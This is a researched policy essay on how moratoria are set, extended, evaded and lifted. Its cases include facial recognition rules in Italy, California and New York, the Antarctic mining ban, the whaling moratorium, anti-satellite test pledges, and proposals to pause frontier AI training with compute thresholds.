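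The latest extension was part of the *Milleproroghe* ("a thousand extensions"), a decree that Italian governments issue every year to postpone expiring deadlines. The government issued it on 31 December 2025, the day the moratorium ran out, but parliament added the extension only while turning the decree into permanent law. That law took effect on 1 March, according to Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 27 febbraio 2026, n. 26* (2026). Such additions apply only from the day after publication, according to a note in Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Testo coordinato Decreto Milleproroghe 2026* (2026), so the moratorium seems to have lapsed for two months. General data protection law still applied, so using facial recognition during that time would have been risky for a shop.

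Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also prohibited police from using facial recognition to identify people in public in real time, with a few exceptions. A country has to pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. Italy's government approved a decree for this purpose on 4 August 2026, days after the European Commission publicly reminded it of what a spokesperson called "a clear prohibition" (Eunews (2026)). Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) reports that the final changes to the decree mainly concerned the collection of biometric data in public places.

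Under the decree, police may use real-time recognition to prevent specific threats, or to look for missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* explains that a public prosecutor must authorise each use, naming the area and the people sought, for up to fifteen days, which may be extended by fifteen more. If police act without authorisation, they must switch the system off and delete the data, unless they obtained it lawfully "on another legal basis". The Garante had warned that this exception was too vague, but the government kept it.

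The decree also covers searches of recorded video. For example, the June draft (Senato della Repubblica, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026) would let police at a stadium store the facial data of everyone who enters, for up to seven days. They could search it only after a crime, to identify someone they already suspected. A later version required them to ask a prosecutor for authorisation within 24 hours of starting a search (Il Sole 24 Ore).

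In September the decree was still awaiting publication and not yet in force. McConvey (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, that Italy had begun using the technology, which suggests that the decree had taken effect by then. Italian police therefore appear to have a governance framework, while businesses remain under the moratorium until the end of 2027. A supermarket seems unlikely to succeed in arguing that the decree is the law that the moratorium was to last until and has ended it early, because the decree's rules on facial recognition cover only police work and criminal investigations.

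The moratorium mainly kept facial recognition out of shops and other private premises. It doesn't deserve much credit for the new police rules, because Italy needed them anyway to use the exceptions in the AI Act. In 2021, before the moratorium began, the Garante had already declared a real-time police system unlawful because it could have become a tool of mass surveillance (Biometric Update's *Real-time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority*).

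### Who gains when nobody acts

| | California police cameras | New York schools | Italian public places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a study required? | No | Yes | No |
| What happened if nobody acted? | The moratorium ended | The moratorium continued | The moratorium ended |
| Who could change that? | Legislature and governor | Education commissioner | Parliament |
| What followed? | Lapse | Ban on facial recognition; schools decide on other biometrics | Two extensions, and separate rules for police |

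Passing a law is difficult, so whoever benefits from inaction has an advantage. In California, supporters of the restriction needed 21 senators, a majority of the assembly and the governor's signature before it expired. Their opponents needed to win at only one of these stages. If the law had instead stayed in force until the legislature repealed it, the police would have needed 21 senators to vote for repeal. Only nine had voted against Bradford's bill, so the restriction would very probably have survived.

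In New York, the schools and companies that wanted the technology had to wait. If the technology office had never finished its report, fingerprint readers would have stayed banned along with facial recognition, although the office saw much less wrong with them. Requiring an official to decide reduces this danger only if the official does decide, and the law gave Rosa no deadline.

Italy's moratorium, like California's, would have expired without renewal, but it was renewed, partly because renewal was easier there. Supporters in California had to pass a separate bill on a subject the police cared about, whereas supporters in Italy could add a clause to a decree that parliament was going to pass anyway. The Italian moratorium also left the police a way to use the technology, so they had less reason to fight it.

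These differences make it hard to say how much the wording of each law mattered. New York's moratorium concerned children, and the school boards that objected to it had less influence than police unions usually do. Requiring a study is also not enough on its own, as the cryptocurrency moratorium showed. New York's school law worked better because it also required a named official to use the study and kept the prohibition in place until she did.

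### Did people obey?

The best evidence of evasion comes from American cities that banned police use of facial recognition without setting an end date. In May 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had asked police elsewhere to run searches for them. San Francisco's police acknowledged at least five requests since the city's 2019 ban and said none had produced a match. The newspaper found at least 13 such searches in Austin after the city restricted the technology in 2020. Some appeared to identify a suspect, and one was followed by an arrest.

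These are minimum figures, because they count only searches that officers recorded or admitted. An officer who phones a friend in the next county may leave no trace. Still, a handful of searches over several years is far fewer than the tens of thousands of scans in San Diego when the practice was legal. The bans probably prevented far more searches than they displaced.

The problem was more serious in New Orleans, where the council banned facial recognition in 2020, then in 2022 allowed police to request individual searches in violent crime cases. From early 2023, however, a private network of more than 200 cameras scanned faces continuously and sent alerts to officers' phones, so police did not need to ask another department for a search. The group that ran the network said the alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests. The police chief suspended the alerts in April 2025, shortly before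 *The Washington Post* published its findings.

There is no comparable count for California's moratorium. Its supporters wrote in the 2023 bill that it had "effectively protected privacy", but they offered no figures and were trying to reinstate it.

The investigative outlet IrpiMedia describes a system at Rome's Olympic stadium that could compare a suspect's face with every spectator's. The interior minister told the senate in March 2025 that the system complied with privacy rules. Just over two months later the Garante challenged it and the ministry suspended it, so the oversight worked, but only after the system was in place. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali says officials have repeatedly cited state secrecy when refusing its requests for information about police use of facial recognition, which makes it very hard for anyone outside the government to know whether other such systems exist.

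## When do temporary stops become permanent?

Italy's moratorium on facial recognition remains in force only because parliament keeps renewing it. More than forty years ago, governments agreed to temporary international stops on mining in Antarctica and on commercial whaling that do not need renewal. The stop on mining became a ban, and the one on whaling is still in force.

### Antarctica gets mining rules

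The diplomats who wrote the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left minerals out because they thought it was too early to deal with them. According to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, a chapter of a US State Department handbook, the question came up in 1970, when companies asked about prospecting in the surrounding ocean. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica and many others don't recognise the claims, so there was no agreement on who could issue a licence.

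The treaty's consultative parties, the countries that run Antarctica together by consensus, responded with a moratorium. The report of the 1975 Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting records that the governments present urged everyone to refrain from commercial exploration and mining while the parties looked for a solution. They repeated the appeal in a 1977 recommendation, printed in English in *Verdrag inzake Antarctica* (1978), part of the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad. The moratorium had no deadline and was to last "while making progress towards the timely adoption of an agreed regime". It gave scientists time to study the risks and discouraged countries from grabbing deposits during talks about who should control them.

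Scientists advised the parties that mining carried great risks, but not great enough to rule it out from the start. Formal negotiations took six years and ended in Wellington in June 1988 with a convention on mining.

Under the convention's strict rules, nobody could explore for or extract minerals without an approved plan. Regulators first had to judge that a project would not significantly harm air, water, wildlife or the climate, that safe technology existed, and that somebody could respond to an accident. A company would generally have to pay for environmental damage even if it had not been careless. In 1988 the moratorium looked like an ordinary success, because governments had held back for thirteen years and used the time to write rules.

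### Why governments abandoned the rules

The convention could take effect only if all seven countries with territorial claims ratified it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Australia Advocates `Wilderness' Status for Antarctica* reported that the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, had expressed reservations on television in April 1989. On 22 May, Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that his country would not sign and would seek a ban instead. This shocked Australia's allies, because Australia had joined the consensus in Wellington. Malthus's *Ice convention ‘closes a gap’* quotes the head of the American polar research programme calling the opposition "very unexpected".

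The parties then negotiated a replacement in just under a year and adopted it in Madrid in October 1991. Article 7 of this Madrid Protocol bans any activity relating to minerals except scientific research. The Protocol took effect in 1998, and no country ever ratified the 1988 convention.

The moratorium gave governments time to write rules, but they discarded the rules before anyone had used them. Writing the rules had not settled whether mining should happen at all, and ratification gave opponents another chance to stop mining.

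The Museum of Climate Change's *Environmental Protocol* credits two oil spills with turning the public against mining. The *Bahía Paraíso*, an Argentine supply ship, ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula in January 1989, and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska that March. Hawke's announcement came two months later, which is consistent with that explanation. But environmental groups had been campaigning for years to make Antarctica a "world park", and the spills probably helped that campaign more than they changed anyone's basic view. Australia also had an economic motive, since its treasurer, Paul Keating, worried that Antarctic mines would compete with Australian ones.

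It mattered more that nobody had much to lose. No company had found an Antarctic deposit worth mining, and oil prices had collapsed in 1986. Hawke could reject the convention without closing a mine or putting anyone out of work. The moratorium may have helped to keep companies from investing there, but only a little. Herzog and Parson note that companies were already reluctant to invest without clear legal rights, and the ice and the distance would have discouraged most of them anyway.

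The moratorium probably had a larger effect on the choice governments faced in 1989. If countries had been free to mine, rejecting the convention would have left Antarctica unprotected, and even people who disliked mining would have had a reason to accept strict rules. With the moratorium in place, Australia could reject the convention and expect mining to stay on hold while it sought something stronger. This was risky, because the parties had promised restraint only while they made progress towards an agreement.

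### What changes in 2048

The Antarctic mining ban has no end date, but a second way of changing it becomes available in 2048. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls the belief that the ban expires that year a common misconception. Even Herzog and Parson describe the ban as a fifty-year moratorium.

Until then, the consultative parties can lift the ban only if they all agree. From 2048, fifty years after the Protocol took effect, any one of them can call a conference to review it. The text, in Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), sets several conditions for lifting the ban at such a conference:

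- A majority of all the parties must vote for the change, including three-quarters of the countries that were consultative parties in 1991.
- Three-quarters of the current consultative parties must then ratify it, including every one of the 1991 group.
- The change must come with binding rules for deciding whether any mining is acceptable, and on what conditions.

Governments would therefore have to write something like the 1988 convention again before anyone could mine.

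The Protocol has one exit, which the United States insisted on. If a conference adopts a change and it has not taken effect within three years, any country can give notice and leave two years later. Herzog and Parson think a country could start this process just by proposing a change, but under the text the three years begin only when a conference adopts one, so a single country can't leave this way on its own. If most countries wanted mining, one of the 1991 group could veto the change by refusing to ratify it, but the others could leave the Protocol after about five years.

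The Antarctic Treaty parties reaffirmed the mining ban in 2016 and 2023. The US embassy told Daily Maverick (2024) that in 2023 they confirmed the ban does not expire "in 2048 or any other year". *The Antarctic Treaty*, by the conservation coalition ASOC, argues that major changes are unlikely because the parties find it so hard to agree on anything. The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* is more cautious because officials from Russia, China and Belarus have publicly mentioned a future interest in Antarctic resources.

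The exemption for research is a more immediate weakness. The State Department handbook says some geological surveys use methods "virtually indistinguishable" from prospecting. Researchers are supposed to announce their work in advance and share the results, but a country can still use the surveys to learn where the oil is. In January 2023 campaigners in Cape Town protested against the arrival of the *Karpinsky*, a Russian ship that surveys the Antarctic seabed.

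Herzog and Parson suggest that even a stricter prohibition might not survive the discovery of a very valuable deposit. Nobody has found such a deposit, so the ban has never been seriously tested.

### The whaling moratorium

Whaling was already an industry when governments stopped it. In 1946 fifteen whaling countries created the International Whaling Commission (IWC) to set catch limits, which it can change only by a three-quarters majority. It ignored its scientists through the 1960s and set the limits far too high. In 1972 a UN conference recommended a ten-year moratorium, but the commission, which then had 14 members, preferred to regulate each species separately. Countries that opposed whaling then joined, and by 1982 they had enough votes to pass a moratorium. It received 25 votes, one more than it needed, with seven against and five abstentions.

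IWC's *The 'moratorium'* explains that members disagreed about the science and about whether whaling was acceptable. Their decision, quoted in full in California Coastal Commission (2010), set every commercial catch limit to zero from the 1985/86 season. The IWC was to assess the effects and consider other limits "by 1990 at the latest". The decision set no end date, so the limits would stay at zero until three-quarters of the voting members agreed to change them.

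The following figures are approximate and leave out subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples, which the moratorium allows.

| Period | Whales killed per year |
|---|---|
| 1960s | about 70,000 |
| 1980 | about 15,000 |
| Around 1990 | a few hundred |
| Mid-2000s | nearly 2,000 |
| Since 2019 | about 1,000 or fewer |

Most of the fall in whaling came before the moratorium, as whalers ran out of large whales, demand shrank and the commission protected the rarest species. Animal Welfare Institute (2018), a campaign group, is probably too generous in crediting the moratorium with saving several species from extinction. Blue and humpback whales had been protected since the 1960s, and by the 1980s most of the catch was minke whales, which were much more numerous. But the moratorium did end most of the remaining whaling, and made illegal hunting of protected species harder to hide among legal catches.

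### The review that changed nothing

In 1990 the commission's scientists reported that some stocks could sustain a limited hunt. Members replied that they first needed a safer way to calculate catch limits, so the scientists developed one, the Revised Management Procedure. It uses records of past catches and estimates of how many whales a stock contains. The limit is lower when the estimates are less certain, and zero when a stock falls below 54 per cent of its original size. The scientists tested the procedure in computer simulations of a century of whaling, including cases where their estimates were badly wrong.

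The commission was slow to adopt the procedure, and in 1993 the chairman of the scientific committee resigned in protest. When members accepted it in 1994, Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (1994) suggested that the moratorium might end within a year. But members also wanted a system of inspectors and observers before lifting the moratorium, and talks about that system continued for more than a decade without agreement.

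The demand for inspectors was reasonable, since Soviet fleets had falsified their catch records for decades. But some members would have opposed whaling even with good inspection, so the whaling countries had reason to suspect that new conditions would keep appearing. In 2010 the commission's leaders proposed a compromise to allow limited commercial catches for ten years under the commission's control. IWC (2010) identifies the size of the catches and international trade in whale products as the hardest points. Members did not adopt the plan.

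The voting rule protects the whaling moratorium, because just over a quarter of the votes is enough to keep the catch limits at zero. In 2006 the whaling countries and their allies won a vote, 33 to 32, to declare the moratorium no longer necessary, but the declaration had no legal effect. In 2018 a majority voted against Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling again, 41 to 27.

### Ways around the moratorium

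A member of the International Whaling Commission that objects to a decision within 90 days is not bound by it. Norway objected to the moratorium in 1982 and used this right to resume commercial whaling in 1993. It now sets its own catch limits with a version of the procedure that the commission has never used. Iceland had not objected, so it left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium. Some members consider that reservation invalid.

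Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It then relied on a clause that lets each country issue its own permits to kill whales for research. Japan killed thousands of whales under these permits and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for scientific research. Japan redesigned the programme and resumed the hunt the following year.

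Japan left the International Whaling Commission in June 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, because it could no longer use the clause that lets members kill whales for research. Its total catch fell by roughly half, though the commission lost what influence it had over Japan's hunt.

### What makes a stop last

Like New York's moratorium in schools, the whaling moratorium meant that people who wanted the activity to resume had to win a decision. Opponents of whaling had needed three-quarters of the votes to end it before 1982, but afterwards its supporters needed that majority to bring it back. Opponents could hold them off by questioning each new report or asking for another safeguard.

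A stop also leaves fewer people each year who would gain from resuming and argue for it, because companies sell their ships, workers find other jobs and customers get used to buying something else. When the activity is new, as mining in Antarctica was, such a group may never form.

Another case that Herzog and Parson describe shows both effects. In 1983 members of the London Convention agreed to stop dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea until experts reported in 1985. The experts reached no clear conclusion, so members extended the moratorium indefinitely. Britain wanted to continue dumping but had to stop because its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. Other countries found ways to dispose of their waste on land. By 1993 most governments no longer needed to dump at sea, and they adopted a ban although the experts still had no evidence of significant harm. Russia, which had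 openly dumped waste that October, changed its plans after Japan promised to help pay for a treatment plant.

Judging from these cases, a stop seems most likely to last when it has no end date, when lifting it requires a large majority or unanimity, and when few people lose much money. It also helps if some supporters object to the activity on principle, as with whaling, since no study will satisfy them. Letting countries opt out or withdraw may help too, although this looks like a weakness. If Norway had been unable to whale legally, it would have had more reason to fight the moratorium or leave the commission. The United States might not have accepted the Madrid Protocol without its exit clause. Three cases are too few to tell which condition matters most, and all three involve activities that were unprofitable or becoming so.

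### Is a lasting stop a failure?

The strongest argument that the whaling moratorium failed is that the commission did not honour the spirit of its own decision. It promised a review based on science, but when the scientists had done the work, the result made almost no difference. A country that accepts a temporary limit and then finds it cannot be lifted will be more careful next time, and other countries will notice. A moratorium that nobody can end may therefore make later ones harder to agree, even if it does some good itself. Opponents of an AI pause also fear that it might never be lifted.

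In its defence, the commission promised only to "consider" other limits, and it did. Members may also change their values during a moratorium. If a government comes to believe that killing whales is wrong, having once described its objection as scientific doesn't oblige it to vote for whaling.

That defence works much better for Antarctica. Governments openly negotiated a new treaty that set out how a later generation could undo it, and all the consultative parties signed. The whaling commission never made a comparable decision. A minority can keep the moratorium going whatever the scientists find, and most of its supporters have never had to argue openly for a permanent ban. People who care mainly about whales can reasonably be pleased with the result, but anyone who agreed to the moratorium as a pause for research has a fair complaint.

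## Do others stop when one party stops first?

Governments jointly negotiated the moratoria on whaling and Antarctic mining. In April 2022 the United States acted alone, promising not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles fired from Earth, and asked other countries to follow. Dozens have since made the same promise, but not China, India or Russia, the only other countries that have run such tests. In 2020 three American technology companies stopped selling facial recognition to police, but their main competitors kept selling it.

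### Why the tests are a problem for everyone

A missile that hits a satellite in low orbit turns it into a cloud of fragments travelling at about the satellite's own speed, which is more than seven kilometres a second. Kamala Harris, who announced the American pledge as vice president, said that a fragment the size of a basketball would destroy another satellite, and that one as small as a grain of sand could do serious damage. Nobody can clear the fragments away. The thin upper air drags the lowest ones down within weeks or months, but higher ones can stay in orbit for decades.

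Altitude therefore matters a great deal, as the last four tests show.

| Test | Approximate altitude | Trackable fragments |
|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 865 km | over 3,500 |
| United States, February 2008 | 250 km | about 170 |
| India, March 2019 | 280 km | about 130 |
| Russia, November 2021 | 480 km | over 1,800 |

The Secure World Foundation, which tracks space security, reports in *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* that more than 2,500 fragments from China's 2007 test were still in orbit 18 years later. Its *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counts 2,773 fragments still in orbit from all of the four countries' anti-satellite tests, so the Chinese test accounts for most of them. The Russian test took place at a lower altitude but was more immediately dangerous, forcing seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian,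 to shelter in their capsules.

### What the United States promised

The US government said in the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022) that it would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing" and wanted this to become an international norm. A direct-ascent missile flies straight up at its target without going into orbit first.

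The promise is narrowly worded. The United States may still develop and deploy these missiles, use them in a war, and test them by aiming at an empty point in space. It may also use jammers, lasers, cyberattacks or weapons already in orbit. It might even be allowed to shoot down a failing satellite again, as it did in 2008, because the government said then that it was protecting people from the satellite's toxic fuel and was not testing a weapon.

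Missile defence is another large gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that an interceptor built to hit a warhead needs nearly the same rocket, guidance and sensors as one built to hit a satellite. A missile with a range of 2,000 km can usually lift the same payload about 1,000 km straight up. A satellite is often the easier target because it follows a predictable path and carries no decoys. A country that regularly tests missile defences is therefore practising much of what it would need to shoot down a satellite.

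People call the pledge both a moratorium and a ban. It has no end date or termination condition, but any president can withdraw it, so it is closer to a moratorium. Congress has never made it law. Two resolutions supporting the idea lapsed at the end of 2022, and the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, an opinion piece from October 2026, reports finding no later bill that would make it binding.

### Who followed

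The American pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests spread quickly among American allies and has hardly spread since. Canada joined in May 2022 and New Zealand two months later. By the end of October, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom had made the promise too, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). Switzerland, Australia and France had joined by early December. The Secure World Foundation's *Space Industry Statement in Support of International Commitments* puts the total at 37 by October 2023, including every member of the European Union. In January 2025 it was 38, counting the United States.

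On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). China and Russia were among those voting against, and India abstained (SpacePolicyOnline, *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*). Only about a quarter of the governments that voted for the resolution have made the commitment themselves. Most of the rest have no missile that could reach a satellite, so they may have seen no point in making it.

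The same is true of most countries that did join. Switzerland and New Zealand gave up nothing, because they could not have shot down a satellite anyway. Japan gave up slightly more, because its navy carries the type of interceptor that the United States used against a satellite in 2008, but it had shown no interest in doing the same.

China and Russia say they want binding rules, but the treaty they have proposed would ban placing weapons in orbit and would not stop them from testing ground-based missiles. The United States calls their draft "fundamentally flawed", in part because it does not adequately define a weapon in space or provide for verification (Raju 2026, *Space security governance*). According to the Lowy Institute piece, each side offers to bind itself only where it gives up little that it values. That fits the positions well, since the American pledge restricts a kind of missile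 test that both Russia and China have run, while their treaty would restrict the orbital interceptors that the United States plans to build.

### Did it cost the United States anything?

The United States gave up very little by pledging not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. It had already shown that it could destroy a satellite with a missile, fired from a fighter aircraft in 1985 and from a ship in 2008, and had seen no need to do so again in the 14 years since. More than half of the world's working satellites are American, so the country has more to lose from debris than anyone else. The Secure World Foundation notes that the Defense Department strongly supported the pledge.

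Anti-satellite missiles are becoming less useful, because armed forces increasingly rely on networks of hundreds or thousands of small satellites, where losing one makes little difference, and because a missile attack is easy to trace. Still, a military planner may not trust a weapon that nobody can test against a real target, and a surprise from China or Russia might make a future US president want the option to test again.

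The United States was therefore better off not testing, whatever others did. In the race to clone the insulin gene, by contrast, a laboratory that paused alone would have lost. The pledge is good evidence that a country will stop first when stopping is in its interest, but weak evidence about whether a country would make a sacrifice in the hope that rivals would follow.

### Have the tests stopped?

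No destructive test of this kind is known to have occurred since Russia's in November 2021, so the three holdouts have acted for five years as though they had joined.

The pledge may not be the reason. Countries carried out four tests that destroyed a satellite between 2007 and 2021, or about one every four years. If tests happen at random at that rate, the chance of none in the four and a half years since the pledge is better than one in four, even if the pledge had no effect. There were also none in the 11 years between the 2008 and 2019 tests, without any pledge. China had avoided destroying another satellite since its 2007 test was widely criticized, and India chose a low target in 2019 partly to limit the debris. Governments were already becoming more careful about debris, and the pledge probably encouraged this a little.

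No binding agreement has followed. A UN working group set up in 2022 to propose norms for behaviour in space failed to agree on a report. When its successor met in July 2026, some governments again asked for a ban on debris-creating tests, possibly a legally binding one. Others objected that this was too narrow because it would not cover weapons based in space or the development and use of anti-satellite missiles. The United States told the meeting that it preferred voluntary rules, and listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour that did not include its own pledge.

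Meanwhile, competition is growing in areas the pledge doesn't cover. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged for the first time that it has weapons in orbit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). In October China fired an interceptor from a satellite, reportedly at a missile launched from Earth. *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) gives the American commander's account, and *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the test left no dangerous debris. The test would not have broken the pledge even if China had made it, because the weapon was already in orbit. China never accepted the restriction, and both countries had their own reasons to want such weapons, so this growth is not displacement.

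### The Soviet Union stopped first in 1983

An earlier pledge on the same subject is a better test, because the United States still had something to gain by continuing. In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, promised that his country would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, as long as others also held back. The Soviet Union had been testing such a weapon since 1968. The United States was developing a newer one but had not yet tested it on a satellite.

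The Reagan administration went ahead with a test of an anti-satellite weapon in September 1985, destroying an old American satellite. Three months later Congress barred the Air Force from testing the weapon against objects in space unless the Soviet Union resumed its own tests. Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the restriction, but the restriction survived, and the Air Force cancelled the weapon in 1988, partly because of its rising cost.

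So the United States did eventually follow, but only after it had shown that its weapon worked, and because Congress insisted. Congress also restricted only the Air Force's dedicated anti-satellite weapon, so the missile defence programme was still able to carry out an interception experiment in orbit in 1986, while the restriction was in force (West, 2026, *U.S. Weapons in Orbit*).

### Three companies in four days

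In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies announced limits on selling facial recognition to American police. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its product, Rekognition, exempting groups that searched for missing children and trafficking victims. The next day Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights".

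IBM's announcement may have put pressure on the other two companies, which followed quickly. But all three were also responding to the same protests, and civil rights groups had been pressing Amazon to stop for two years.

IBM, Microsoft and Amazon gave up little when they stopped offering facial recognition to police. IBM was a minor supplier, and Microsoft said it was not selling to US police departments anyway. Amazon's best-known police customer, a sheriff's office in Oregon, had been paying about $7 a month. The companies that supplied most police departments, including NEC and Idemia, did not stop. Clearview AI, which compares faces with billions of photographs copied from the internet, immediately said it would continue. It claimed about 2,400 American police agencies as users in 2020 and more than 3,100 a year later. It was already growing quickly before the others withdrew, so the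 increase doesn't show that it took their customers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had warned that the country might be no better off if responsible companies left the market to less scrupulous ones.

Microsoft made its moratorium conditional on a law that only Congress can pass, and Congress does not appear to have passed it. Members introduced bills to suspend federal use of facial recognition in 2020, 2021 and 2023, but none passed. States and cities wrote their own rules, including California's temporary rule for body cameras. Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice" in May 2021, so it no longer has an end date.

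Neither company appears to have withdrawn its pledge, and in 2024 Microsoft added a similar restriction to the terms of a newer AI service. But the pledges were narrower than many people had assumed. In early 2024 a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to search images for things such as weapons. Amazon replied that its moratorium covered only face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations. In 2023 journalists revealed that IBM had a British government contract worth about £55 million for a biometrics system that would include facial recognition. IBM said this was not the general-purpose technology it had given up.

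### What following depended on

Most of those who followed gave up little by stopping. The same promise can also require one country to give up more than another. American forces depend heavily on satellites, so China and Russia have more reason to want a proven way of destroying American satellites than the United States has to want a way of destroying theirs. They may see an offer of equal restraint as an attempt to protect the American advantage.

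Other countries can easily see whether a country is keeping its promise not to destroy satellites. The Pentagon's space command counted more than 1,500 fragments on the day of Russia's 2021 test. The State Department called the American commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). Outsiders have no similar way to check which police departments use a company's software, and the FBI project came to light only because federal agencies have to publish lists of such uses. Being able to detect tests protects a country that stops from secret cheating, but it did not persuade China or Russia to join, because cheating was not their main objection.

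Rivals also gain much more from some pauses than from others. China could not use the destructive tests that the United States gave up, but when Amazon stopped serving police, a department could buy a competing product within days. If a company gives up a large market, its pledge will be expensive to keep, and the companies that benefit will have even less reason to join. Amazon and Microsoft avoided this problem because the police market was small for them.

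None of the pledges of 2020 and 2022 depended on what rivals did, so a rival lost nothing by ignoring them. Under Congress's 1985 restriction, however, a single Soviet test would have freed the Air Force to resume its own. The Soviet Union therefore had a reason to keep refraining from tests, and it did, although by then it had already gone three years without one.

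## What AI pause proposals ask for

Congress's restriction of 1985 depended on what the Soviet Union did, and most proposals to hold back AI also depend on what a rival company, a government or China does. The proposals differ in how much they would stop. A pause is a moratorium, while a slowdown lets the activity continue at a lower speed, like Clifton Park's cap on new homes. A conditional limit lets developers cross a set line only after they show that their safeguards are good enough. People often call all of these pauses, even when a measure's authors reject the word.

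Most of the proposals concern training frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Training begins with pretraining, in which thousands of specialised chips process enormous amounts of text and other data, often for months. Several proposals aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at all mental tasks.

### The letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, a charity called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by all the main developers. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories said, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write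 shared safety rules, and independent experts would check that developers followed them. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

The letter allowed work on models no stronger than GPT-4 to continue, but there was no agreed way to tell whether an unfinished model would be "more powerful". The pause was to last at least six months, and the letter included no test for deciding when it should end.

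No laboratory adopted the pause and no government imposed one. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the letter lacked technical detail and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. The company may therefore have met the letter's terms for part of the six months without changing its plans. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Governments became more active that year. The White House obtained promises from seven companies to test their models before release, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety. The letter probably helped to get ministers' attention, but the popularity of ChatGPT would have drawn much of it anyway.

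Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to learning human psychology from bacteria. This is a fair objection to pausing for technical research, but it has less force against pausing to write rules, which was the letter's other purpose.

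### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the same institute organised a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Tens of thousands of people signed within weeks.

The statement's proposed prohibition would be a moratorium, because it includes conditions for lifting it. It would not affect today's chatbots or any work that doesn't lead towards superintelligence. But the statement does not specify which work does, who should enforce the prohibition, or who should decide that scientists agree. The parties to the biodiversity convention likewise asked for an "adequate scientific basis" for geoengineering without specifying who should decide whether it was adequate.

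### A draft agreement with numbers

A month later, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, published a detailed plan for such a prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition open to every country. The two would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement.

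The plan uses the amount of arithmetic in a training run as a rough measure of danger, since nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Countries would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) operations, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would remain unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, and the plan also allows for specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

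To prevent secret training, governments would trace existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, by a rough calculation, would take one to two weeks to reach the lower threshold and two to four years to reach the upper one. Under the plan's assumptions, a small unmonitored group could therefore do little damage.

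Limits on computing would become less effective if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a permitted training run could produce a model that would have needed 243 times as much computing at the start. They therefore want governments to forbid research that advances general AI or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Training that governments approved could use only methods already on a list. Countries that broke the agreement or stayed outside it could face sanctions, and if those failed, members could take further steps to disrupt their work.

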